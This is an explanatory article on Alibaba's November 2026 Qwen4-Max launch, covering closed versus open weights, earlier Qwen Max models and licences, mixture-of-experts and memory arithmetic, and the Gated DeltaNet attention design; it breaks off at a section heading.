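# Qwen4-Max: Alibaba's November 2026 flagship AI model and its closed weights

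## What Alibaba released in November 2026

Qwen4-Max is a large language model made by the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company Alibaba. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue any text it receives, which lets it answer questions, write software and do much else. Alibaba calls its family of models Qwen and the largest model of each generation "Max", so Qwen4-Max is the largest of the fourth generation. The company opened a preview on 11 November 2026 and put the finished model on general sale on 16 November. Customers can use it only through Alibaba's own services, because the company has not released the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

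During the preview, developers needed Alibaba's Token Plan subscription, while other users could try the model in the Qwen app and several other products, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). Seyfferth's *Alibaba öffnet Qwen4-Max als zweiwöchige Vorschau* (2026) gave 25 November as the preview's closing date. The model became generally available before then, five days after the preview opened, through QwenCloud, Alibaba's platform for developers, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba also added it to Qwen Studio, its site for trying the models; Qoder, its programming tool; and QwenWork, a product for office tasks. Caixin's *Alibaba Releases New Qwen Model, Consolidates AI Office Tools* (2026) reports that Alibaba created QwenWork in August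 by combining three earlier products, QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong.

The model takes in text, images and video, up to one million tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one). Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presented the closed weights as the main news of the launch. Bloomberg also reported, in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), that Alibaba had held the weights back and that it would soon make smaller versions available.

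### What a person can do with the weights

A language model is a program that converts text to numbers, multiplies and adds them many times over, and produces a probability for each possible next token. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by, and "2.4 trillion parameters" is a count of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions are good. When training ends, the weights are a set of files, and the developer can publish them or keep them private.

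A model has open weights if its developer publishes them. Otherwise the weights are closed, and outsiders can use the model only through an app or an API (application programming interface). With an API, a customer's software sends text and the name of the model it wants over the internet to the provider's computers. The provider runs the model, sends back the output and charges for the tokens in both the input and output. This is more convenient for many purposes, because the customer needs no special hardware. But several things that matter to businesses and researchers are either impossible or up to the provider.

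Privacy is the obvious advantage of open weights. Everything a customer sends to an API passes through another company's computers, whereas a hospital or law firm that has the weights can run the model on its own machines without sending documents outside. Other cloud companies can also host an open model, which gives customers a choice of whom to trust and what to pay.

Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples to teach it a house style, a specialist vocabulary or a new skill. API users can do this only if the provider offers it as a service, and Alibaba Cloud listed fine-tuning as unsupported for an older Qwen-Max model.

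Researchers care more about inspection. An API returns little besides finished output. Someone with the weights can record the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it runs, alter them and see how the answer changes. Much of the research into hidden or unwanted behaviour works this way. Weights can't be read like a program's source code, and nobody can predict what a model will do by looking through 2.4 trillion numbers. But having them lets outsiders run these experiments and check a developer's description of the design against the files.

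Downloading a model also lets users keep the same version, even if the provider later updates or withdraws it. For its 2025 models, Alibaba Cloud offered dated "snapshots" to developers who wanted a fixed version, but typically maintained each one for only a month after the next came out. That is a short time for a company that has to test a product before it ships, or for a scientist who wants others to be able to repeat a result. By 27 November, Alibaba had already retired the preview version of Qwen4-Max and moved its old name to the standard rate, as Kowalski (2026) noted in *Alibaba retires Qwen4-Max-Preview and switches the old ID to standard pricing*. Previews are meant to be temporary, so this probably surprised few users, but they had no say in it.

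Anyone who can modify a model's weights can also weaken its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack, but further training on a fairly small set of examples can undo much of this. A company that offers a model through an API can also filter requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's machine, and it can't recall the files once people have downloaded them. People who favour open weights for the sake of privacy or research have to accept this risk.

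"Open source" is a stronger term than "open weights", although companies and journalists often use the two interchangeably. Strictly, an open-source model comes with its training code and its training data, or at least a full account of the data, so that others can rebuild the model as well as run it. Publishing only the weights is closer to giving away a finished program without its source code. Open weights also come with a licence, which may forbid some uses. When Alibaba declared in September 2025 that it remained "committed to open-sourcing Qwen", it was in practice promising downloadable weights. The November launch did include one piece of open-source software. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plugin that has the model produce a quick first draft of a long job and then improve it as the user comments. The plugin is separate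 from the model, so publishing it does not make the model available.

### Tokens, the context window and agents

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens. A common English word is usually one token and a rare one may be three or four, so a thousand tokens come to roughly 750 English words. Images and video are also converted into tokens. The model does a round of arithmetic for each token, so tokens are the natural unit for measuring computation and for billing.

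The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the reply. A million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, or several long novels. Qwen3.8-Max, the August flagship, already had a window of this size. The older Qwen-Max model mentioned above had a window of 32,768 tokens, and Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, had 262,144.

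The context window holds both the prompt and the reply, so a user can enter slightly less than the advertised million tokens. Alibaba Cloud published the limits for Qwen3.7-Max, an earlier model with a window of exactly 1,000,000 tokens. It allowed prompts of up to 991,808 tokens and replies of up to 131,072, but not both at once, because together they exceed the window. A prompt of the maximum length left 8,192 tokens for the reply, perhaps a dozen pages. Qwen4-Max may divide its window differently. Any model may also accept a prompt that long without making good use of a detail 900,000 tokens back.

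Long windows matter most for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Suppose a user wants to find out why a piece of software crashes. The model writes a command, such as one that opens a file, and an ordinary program runs it and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the result and writes the next command, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Each step adds tokens, so a task that begins with a one-line request can use hundreds of thousands. Alibaba (2026) reported an internal test in which Qwen3.8-Max spent 16 days on a single software project. According to 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max预览版* (2026), Alibaba's November preview emphasized completing practical tasks like these more than answering questions.

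### Three percent at a time

Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. Like many other large models, it uses a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. In the simplest kind of language model, every token passes through every parameter, which would be far too slow at this size.

It works as follows. Many of the model's layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, the "experts". When a token arrives at such a layer, a small component called the router gives each expert a score for that token. The layer then runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more influence to those that scored higher. If x is the list of numbers that represents the token, the result is

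g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x),

where E₁ to Eₖ are the k chosen experts and each g is the share that the router assigned to that expert. The others do no work on this token. The name misleads a little, since nobody appoints one expert for law and another for chemistry. The division of labour emerges in training and often follows no subject that a person would recognise.

The parameters that do take part, which include the chosen experts and the components that every token uses, are the active parameters. Deutscher gives the figures for Qwen4-Max as 71 billion active out of 2.4 trillion:

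71 billion ÷ 2,400 billion ≈ 0.03, or about 3 percent.

The computation for each token depends mainly on the number of active parameters. As a rule of thumb, each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 142 billion operations. A model that used all its parameters would need 4.8 trillion, about 34 times as many. This estimate excludes the work of looking back over earlier text, which grows with the length of the context. Qwen3.8-Max also had 2.4 trillion parameters, but Alibaba put its active count at 95 billion, or 4 percent. The new model is therefore about the same size as the old one but uses a quarter fewer parameters for each token.

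The memory needed to run Qwen4-Max depends on all 2.4 trillion parameters, even though only 71 billion are used for each token. Stan writes that only part of the model runs for each request, which is a fair summary for most readers, but Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) is more exact in giving the 71 billion as a figure per token. The model selects experts again for every token, so a long request will probably use a large share of them, and all of them have to be ready in fast memory. At one byte per parameter, already a compressed format, 2.4 trillion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes. Holding them takes at least 13 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, before allowing room for the user's text. Deutscher also reports another 328 billion parameters in a separate lookup table, which would add to the total.

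Qwen4-Max is so large that almost nobody could run it at home, even if its weights were open. Open weights would directly benefit companies with their own servers, universities with access to a cluster, and cloud providers that could spread the cost of the memory over many customers. Everyone else would benefit indirectly, through cheaper or more private hosting and through researchers' findings.

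### Alibaba and its rivals

Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Announces Comprehensive Full Stack AI Upgrade for the Agentic Era* (2026) describes the parent group as a technology company focused on e-commerce and cloud computing. The cloud business rents out computers and sells access to the group's AI models. Alibaba's Qwen team, which announced Qwen4-Max, became known abroad largely by giving models away. In January 2026 Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, counted more than a billion downloads of Qwen-based models and over 200,000 derivatives made by other people. In 2025 Alibaba said it wanted to make Qwen the "operating system of the AI era", which other developers would build on.

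Alibaba compares its top models with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, American companies that sell their strongest models as closed services. In China it competes with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and by 3 August Alibaba was claiming that Qwen3.8-Max had narrowly beaten it, according to Fortune's *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). The Chinese companies also compete to offer the best model for download. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts that Moonshot and Z.ai had been taking turns in the lead while Alibaba released only its smaller models and kept its Max models closed.

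In August Alibaba joined that competition by releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model that anyone could download. In November it launched Qwen4-Max, which has the same headline parameter count, but kept its weights closed and promised to open only the smaller models of the new generation.

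## Closed Max models and the one exception, January 2025 to September 2026

For most of Qwen's history, Alibaba has sold access to its largest models and given away smaller ones, so keeping Qwen4-Max closed is a return to that practice.

The division between open and closed models goes back at least to 2024. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 took from Tencent's technology desk, says the Qwen team was already contrasting its large open model, Qwen-72B, with a large closed one when it described its first generation. Alibaba later offered Qwen-Max-0428 only through a chat site and an API. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the start of the Max line to January 2025, when Qwen2.5-Max came out, but the name is older. Qwen2.5-Max was also closed, and Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B to compare it with an open model of its own.

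### What Alibaba kept and what it published

Qwen3-Max followed in September 2025. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3-Max*, put the model's size at over a trillion parameters and its training data at 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba wrote that the model's error fell smoothly during training, with no sudden jumps that would have forced engineers to go back to an earlier copy. Compared with Qwen2.5-Max, the run used 30 percent more of the chips' theoretical computing capacity and lost a fifth as much time to hardware failures. Alibaba offered the model through its API and the Qwen Chat site, but nobody else could run it themselves.

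At about the same time, the company released two open models that take in more than text. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B handles images and video, and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B handles sound as well. (In the names, 235B means 235 billion parameters in total, and A22B means 22 billion active ones.) Both came under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software on easy conditions. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reports that Qwen3-Max scored just below Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model less than a quarter of its size, on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. By that measure, people who relied on the open models were missing very little.

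The gap between the open and closed models widened in 2026. Qwen keeps a dated list of its open releases on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 16 February the team published Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and over the next two weeks it added seven smaller models, the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters. In April it published two Qwen3.6 models, with 35 billion and 27 billion parameters. The next entry is for Qwen3.8, in August, so the list has no Qwen3.7 model.

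Meanwhile, Alibaba was releasing more closed models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max, which came out in May, as closed. Alibaba disclosed less about Qwen3.7-Max than it had about Qwen3-Max, giving neither a parameter count nor a description of the architecture. It had also begun to charge for access to Qwen Code, its command-line programming tool, and the leadership of the Qwen team had changed. The article infers from these changes that Alibaba now cared more about earning money from its best models than about spreading them widely. That is a reasonable guess, but Alibaba had not given it as a reason.

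| Max model | Date | Weights | Open models of the same generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed | Qwen2.5-72B and others |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and others |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | By May 2026 | Closed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3.6-27B |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Closed | None on Qwen's list |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, text only | Qwen3.8-27B and others |
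| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed | Smaller models promised at launch |

### Were the earlier flagships open?

The summary of Stan's report on the November launch reads, "Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, its weights stay closed." Whether this is right depends on what counts as a flagship.

The claim holds up reasonably well if "flagship" means the most prominent model of a generation. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was the first Qwen3.5 model Alibaba published and the largest open one, and many people would call it a flagship. 华尔街见闻 also uses the word this way. Its article mentions that Qwen had opened flagship models several times before, then describes Qwen3.8 as the first open model of Max scale.

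The claim is wrong for the Max tier. Before Qwen4-Max, only one Max model had open weights, and at least five did not: Qwen-Max-0428 and the first four in the table. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the November launch, makes a narrower comparison, contrasting Qwen4-Max only with Qwen3.8-Max, and notes that Qwen3.8-Max was the first of its line with public weights.

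Alibaba's top-tier Qwen models had been closed all along, and the shift from open to closed weights happened in the tiers below. Alibaba held back a Plus model, the tier just under Max, and the largest open model on Qwen's list fell from 397 billion parameters in February to 35 billion in April. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* is therefore wrong to describe that model as part of the shift and to say that top-tier Qwen models had been closed only "since late 2025". Developers who had been content with the open models in 2025 still had good reason to feel the change by May.

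### Qwen3.8-Max comes in two versions

Alibaba first showed Qwen3.8-Max in mid-July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, days after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* reports that the team ranked its preview just behind Anthropic's Fable 5 but published no test results. Moonshot put K3's weights online on 27 July.

The full launch came on 2 August, or 3 August according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026). The difference may be due to time zones. Alibaba promised to release the weights the following week and kept that promise. Qwen's list gives 12 August for the large model and 14 August for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, while 华尔街见闻 gives 13 August for the large model's weights. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* puts both releases "within a week" of the launch, but by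 Qwen's dates they came 10 and 12 days after it.

The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, six times as many as the largest open Qwen3.5 model. Its open release was remarkable because only a few months earlier Alibaba had declined even to state the size of Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba called the downloadable model Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and reserved the name Qwen3.8-Max for the paid service built on it, which offered more than the download.

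Qwen listed the differences between the service and the download in the model card, the description that accompanies the files on Hugging Face. The download handles only text, while the service also accepts images and video. Users of the service can switch off "thinking", the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Thinking is always on in the download, though users can choose from three levels of effort. The service also comes with built-in tools and a context window of a million tokens by default.

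According to its model card, the downloadable version has a context window of 262,144 tokens by default, which users can extend to 1,010,000. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the open version as lacking the million-token window, which is true only of the default setting. Some users will need the extension. For demanding work, Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and another 131,072 for the answer. The total of 393,216 tokens is one and a half times the default window, before counting the user's own text.

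The lack of vision in the downloadable files is a more serious limitation. Alibaba had trained the model on images and text together from the start, and promoted its ability to check its own work visually, for example by looking at how a web page appears on screen. Qwen3.8-27B did include vision, under the ordinary Apache 2.0 licence, so a laboratory that wanted to study how a Qwen3.8 model processes images had to use one with about one percent of the larger model's parameters.

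华尔街见闻 considers this kind of split common among companies that publish weights, because the extra features give customers a reason to keep paying for the service. Its other example is MiniMax, a Chinese company that opened its H3 video model but kept some components that affect picture quality for its own cloud. Along with K3's weights, Moonshot published a technical report and some of the software it used to run the model at scale. For Qwen3.8, Alibaba released the architecture's dimensions and advice on running the model, but did not explain how it had trained a model of that size.

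Alibaba could also change the hosted model after releasing the downloadable version. On 2 September it released an update, qwen3.8-max-0902, with better coding, image analysis and tool use, Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Alibaba updates Qwen3.8 Max as Chinese AI rivals target workplace tools*. Copies that people had already downloaded did not include these improvements.

### The licence and the reported revenue share

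Alibaba wrote a new Qwen3.8-Max License for the large model instead of using Apache 2.0. The license lets people run, copy, modify, fine-tune and host the model, and sell products they make from it. Two conditions apply to large businesses.

According to 华尔街见闻, one requirement is that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name prominently.

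The other requires a company to get a separate licence from Qwen before using the model commercially if its revenue has exceeded $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. It applies only to two kinds of business: "Model as a Service", which means selling other people access to a model, and "AI Work Assistant". Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) adds that Model as a Service covers fine-tuning for customers as well as running the model for them, and that the licence has no geographic restrictions. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports exemptions for internal use and for some single-purpose tools and tools unrelated to productivity.

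华尔街见闻 describes the $50 million as the revenue of the whole corporate group, not just its revenue from Qwen. A cloud provider with sales of $5 billion would therefore need Alibaba's permission to rent out access to the model, even if it had earned nothing from it yet. A start-up offering the same service with sales of $10 million would not need permission, nor would a bank with sales of $5 billion that runs the model for its own staff.

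eWeek sees a sales funnel in these terms. On this view, developers start with the free 27-billion-parameter model, their products grow until they need the large one, and then they reach the $50 million limit and have to pay Alibaba one way or another. This would apply to a successful maker of office assistants. It would not apply to most other successful companies, since the limit concerns only those two lines of business. Forkast's explanation fits the text better: the licence protects Alibaba's own API from large competitors that would otherwise sell the same model.

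The licence also helps show what became of an earlier report. On 7 August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) relayed a story from the Chinese site IT Home that Alibaba planned to take a share of the revenue large commercial users earned with its next open model, perhaps from the following week. Alibaba reportedly had not decided on a percentage and was still negotiating. This would have been new for Qwen, because customers who ran the open models in their own data centres generally paid nothing.

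Alibaba did not adopt a revenue share as a public, standard term. Accounts of the licence describe revenue thresholds above which a company must get separate permission, but no percentage that it must pay. The plan may have survived in private contracts, because a company above the threshold has to negotiate with Alibaba, which could ask for a share of revenue. The report and the licence also came out close together and concern similar companies, which suggests that the report was at least partly right. It is not public whether any company has signed such a contract, or on what terms.

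Moonshot's licence for K3 has much the same structure but sets different thresholds and covers a different range of businesses. By August, the licences for China's two largest open models both required big hosting companies to deal directly with the developer. Alibaba still licensed its smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0.

### Running 2.4 trillion parameters

The model card gives enough detail to see where the 2.4 trillion parameters are. The model has 92 layers, each with 512 experts to choose from and one more that every token uses. An expert in this type of model normally consists of three tables of numbers, here 8,192 by 2,048 each:

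3 × 8,192 × 2,048 ≈ 50.3 million parameters per expert

513 experts × 92 layers × 50.3 million ≈ 2.38 trillion parameters

Nearly the whole model therefore consists of experts. For each token, every layer runs ten of its 512 experts plus the shared expert, which uses about 51 billion parameters across all layers. The attention layers and vocabulary tables add about 44 billion, bringing the total per token to the 95 billion that Alibaba reports.

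The memory these experts take up depends on how precisely the server stores each parameter. Developers often train with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter and then "quantize" the model, which means rounding the numbers to fit in fewer bits. This saves memory but usually makes the model slightly less accurate. Qwen published versions at 16 and 8 bits, and another company, Inferact, made versions at 4 bits.

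华尔街见闻 mentions Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI355X, two of the larger AI chips. Each has about 288 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has roughly 2.3 terabytes.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights alone | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.8 terabytes | 3 |
| 8 | 2.4 terabytes | 2 |
| 4 | 1.2 terabytes | 1 |

华尔街见闻 gives a minimum of two servers for both the 16-bit and the 8-bit versions. That is right for the 8-bit version, whose weights are slightly too large for one server. It looks slightly too low for the 16-bit version, because the weights take up 4.8 terabytes and two servers hold 4.6.

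The model also needs working memory for whatever it is reading. In 23 of its 92 layers it stores 2,048 numbers for every token in the context, so that it can refer back to them. (The other 69 use a memory of fixed size.) At two bytes per number, this makes

23 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 94 kilobytes per token.

A conversation that fills the standard window of 262,144 tokens takes up about 25 gigabytes of memory, and one that fills the extended window takes up about 95. After loading the 4-bit version, a single server has about 1.1 terabytes left, enough for around 40 full standard windows or 11 extended ones at once. These are upper limits because the software also uses some of that memory. Most requests are much shorter, so one server could support a fair-sized office.

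Memory is only part of the difficulty. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips at every layer. Engineers need fast links and specialized software to keep expensive hardware from sitting idle. Qwen also trained the model to predict several tokens ahead. In the example settings, it drafts three tokens at a time and then checks them together, which saves time when the predictions are right.

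For a model of this size, the hardware kept out far more people than the licence did.

### Who ran it

vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed, the three main programs for serving large models, all supported Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, so a company with suitable machines could set it up without writing its own software. There is much less evidence of which companies did so.

The model's Hugging Face page showed 978 downloads over a month and one app that used it. Those numbers are tiny for Qwen. In August, Alibaba claimed over three billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivative models for the whole family, according to eWeek. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a hosting company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it. But hobbyists and students, who produce most downloads of small models, could do little with this one.

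Cloudflare, an American company that runs websites and software for other businesses, listed Qwen3.8-Max in its developer documentation. It was probably passing requests on to Alibaba's service at that point, because the sample response in the documentation is dated 6 August, six days before Qwen published the weights, and uses the name of Alibaba's hosted model. Cloudflare could have done the same with a closed model, so the listing doesn't show that open weights had led to competition among hosts. To run the weights itself, Cloudflare would need a separate licence, because its annual revenue is far above $50 million.

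*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* expected the main benefits to come from hosting companies competing on price and privacy, and from smaller models that learn from the large one. The licence hinders competition between hosts, because the companies best equipped to host a 2.4-trillion-parameter model are large cloud providers, which have to ask Alibaba first. Smaller hosts can compete without asking, but they have to find the hardware.

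The weights may have mattered more as a signal. Forkast reported that Alibaba's shares rose 7 percent in Hong Kong and 4.5 percent in New York on the release. Alibaba also kept publishing models. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, reported that on 26 August it released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model that gave an early look at the Qwen4 architecture.

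### The September roadmap

Alibaba presented its plans for the next Qwen generations on 22 September, at its annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. According to the company's press release, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), Qwen 4 was in training, and Alibaba projected that the Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series would grow to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of a 10-trillion-parameter model would take up ten terabytes and require five of the eight-chip servers described above. Even with open weights, fewer organizations could run such a model than could run Qwen3.8-Max.

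Most of the announcement was about the business of running models for other people. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. The company's chip division introduced the Zhenwu V900, a processor with 216 gigabytes of memory that it plans to sell from early 2027. Alibaba also reported that Qwen3.8-Max had spent over a month improving its own training without human help. The model designed training procedures, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors over 33 rounds, and its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 45.

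When Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max in August, it also announced the model's weights and gave a week for their release. In its September statement on Qwen 4, Alibaba described training progress and the size of the successors but did not commit to publishing the weights of the next Max model.

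## The new attention layers, published in August 2026

Alibaba published the main ideas behind Qwen4-Max eleven weeks before it previewed the model. They appeared in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open 125-billion-parameter model released on 26 August that uses 6 billion parameters for each token. The Qwen team's paper, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the equations and many of the experiments behind the design. Alibaba's launch post for Qwen4-Max is much less detailed, so most of what outsiders know about how the flagship handles long text comes from the smaller model.

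The company had previewed an architecture this way before. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* introduced 80-billion-parameter models that mix two kinds of attention layer. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post about running the new model with the SGLang software, says that the Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 models used such a mix. Flash-Next keeps one kind, Gated DeltaNet (GDN), and replaces the other with Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA).

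The 125 billion figure excludes a lookup table of 51 billion parameters and another 4 billion parameters used to draft upcoming tokens. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, warns that the headline figure understates the size of the files by roughly a third.

For its main result, the Qwen team compared Flash-Next with Qwen3.7-Plus, which has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token. Both were "base" models, which had not yet had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Flash-Next scored higher on eight of 14 benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the other six. It had about a third as many active parameters and trained on about a third as many tokens, so its training took roughly a ninth of the computation. The team had changed the attention layers, the connections between layers, the lookup table and the training method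 all at once, so this comparison doesn't show how much the attention layers contributed. The team varied those layers separately in smaller experiments.

### Why long inputs are expensive

Attention lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The key works like a label and the value like the contents filed under it. To process a token, the layer multiplies its query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products to get a total that is higher when the two match well. The layer then converts the totals into shares that add up to one, multiplies each value by its share, and outputs the sum. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own learned way of making queries.

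The tenth token has ten keys to compare (including its own) and the millionth has a million. For a text of n tokens, the number of comparisons is

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

A thousand tokens require about 500,000 comparisons per head, and a million tokens require about 500 billion, so making the text a thousand times longer multiplies the work by a million.

The layer also has to keep the key and value of every token. These make up the model's working memory, called the KV cache, which takes 94 kilobytes per token in Qwen3.8-Max and grows in proportion to the text. Li, Lou and Li (2026) calculated in *GATESIGHT*, a study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, that the cache of Qwen3.8-27B takes up 16 gigabytes at 256,000 tokens and 64 gigabytes at a million. A chip with 141 gigabytes of memory can therefore serve only four requests of 260,000 tokens at once, even though only 16 of the model's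 64 layers use ordinary attention.

These two burdens matter at different times. When a model processes a prompt (prefill), it handles many tokens in parallel, and the arithmetic takes most of the time. When it writes the reply (decoding), it produces one token at a time and has to fetch the stored keys and values again for each token, so its speed depends mostly on how quickly the chip can read its memory.

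### Gated DeltaNet stores corrections

GDN avoids both kinds of growth because each head stores old and new information together in a fixed-size grid of numbers, S, rather than keeping a separate record of each token. The head updates S as each token arrives.

With t for the current token, the update in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* is:

S̃ = αₜSₜ₋₁

eₜ = vₜ − S̃ᵀkₜ

Sₜ = S̃ + βₜkₜeₜᵀ

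yₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

Here kₜ, vₜ and qₜ are the token's key, value and query, yₜ is the output, and Sₜ₋₁ is the grid as the previous token left it. The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old grid to keep, and S̃ is the grid after this fading. S̃ᵀkₜ is the value the faded grid returns for the current key (the small ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places), and the error eₜ is the difference between the new value and that one. The number βₜ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to write. The model computes αₜ and βₜ separately for each token, so it can learn to keep a name and let a comma fade.

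For example, if each key has two numbers and each value has one, the grid is a pair of numbers. Let the old grid be (10, 4), the key (1, 0), the new value 12, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

1. Fading turns the grid into (9, 3.6).
2. Looking up the key gives 1 × 9 + 0 × 3.6 = 9.
3. The error is 12 − 9 = 3.
4. Half of the error, 1.5, goes into the first position, and the grid becomes (10.5, 3.6).

A query of (1, 0) now returns 10.5, which is closer to 12 than before. With β close to 1, it would return almost exactly 12. If the new value had been 9, the error would have been zero and the layer would have written nothing. Simpler memories of this type add the whole value every time. Without fading, such a memory would have gone from 10 to 22, and the stored value would have kept growing each time the same fact came up.

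In Flash-Next, each of the 36 GDN layers has 48 grids of 128 by 128 numbers. At four bytes per number, the grids take up about 113 megabytes in total, whether the text is a paragraph or a million tokens long.

### Why one layer in four keeps direct access

A fixed-size memory has to lose some information. In the example, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) use separate positions, so they don't interfere with each other. A third key, such as (0.6, 0.8), overlaps with both, and writing under it changes what they return. With 128 numbers per key, the memory has room for only 128 keys that don't overlap, and a long document needs far more.

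Fading also erases a lot. Li and colleagues measured how many tokens it takes for a GDN head in Qwen3.8-27B to lose half of what it holds. The median was 24 tokens, but every layer had some heads that took fewer than five and others that took more than a thousand. Most heads therefore hold mainly the last sentence or two, while a minority retain some information for much longer. That may be enough to follow an argument, but it is poorly suited to recovering an exact invoice number from 300 pages earlier.

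For this reason every fourth layer in the design is an attention layer, with a separate key and value for each token. When Li and colleagues set the output of three early attention layers in Qwen3.8-27B to zero, the model still scored 96.2 percent on an 8,000-token version of RULER, a test of finding and combining details in long text. When they also removed layer 23, another attention layer, the score fell to 39.1 percent, even though all 48 GDN layers were still working.

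The Qwen team compared the mixed design with two alternatives in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a model to see what difference it makes. The team trained three models, each with 28 layers and 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The first used ordinary attention in every layer. The second used it in one layer out of four and limited the rest to a sliding window of the last 128 tokens. The third, the mixed design, replaced the sliding windows with GDN. The team trained all three on 400 billion tokens in texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, then on 80 billion in texts of up to about 32,000.

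| Benchmark | Full attention | Sliding window | GDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.65 | 66.30 | 66.26 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 37.59 | 40.67 | 42.82 |
| SuperGPQA (knowledge) | 21.76 | 22.45 | 23.45 |
| MATH | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.13 | 74.22 | 77.07 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.78 | 65.88 | 68.72 |
| MMMLU (many languages) | 47.74 | 51.33 | 54.83 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
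| MultiPL-E (programming) | 39.73 | 41.93 | 47.48 |
| Average | 49.87 | 51.15 | 53.81 |

The GDN model beat full attention on eight of the nine tests, by an average of almost four points, even though GDN layers take less compute. The sliding-window model also scored higher than full attention on average, though most of its layers could attend to only 128 tokens. Giving every layer access to the whole text does not seem to help much on tests like these.

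The table is weaker evidence for the exact mix that Alibaba chose. It includes no model with GDN alone and none with a ratio other than three to one. The team writes that regular full attention is particularly important for long texts, but these benchmarks are mostly short questions. The team also cautions that the results don't show which component caused each improvement.

Pretraining results can also be misleading. When the team removed word-position information from the full-attention layers, it saw little difference during pretraining. But after the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the altered version was much more likely to write without stopping, so the team kept the position information.

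### How QSA chooses what to read

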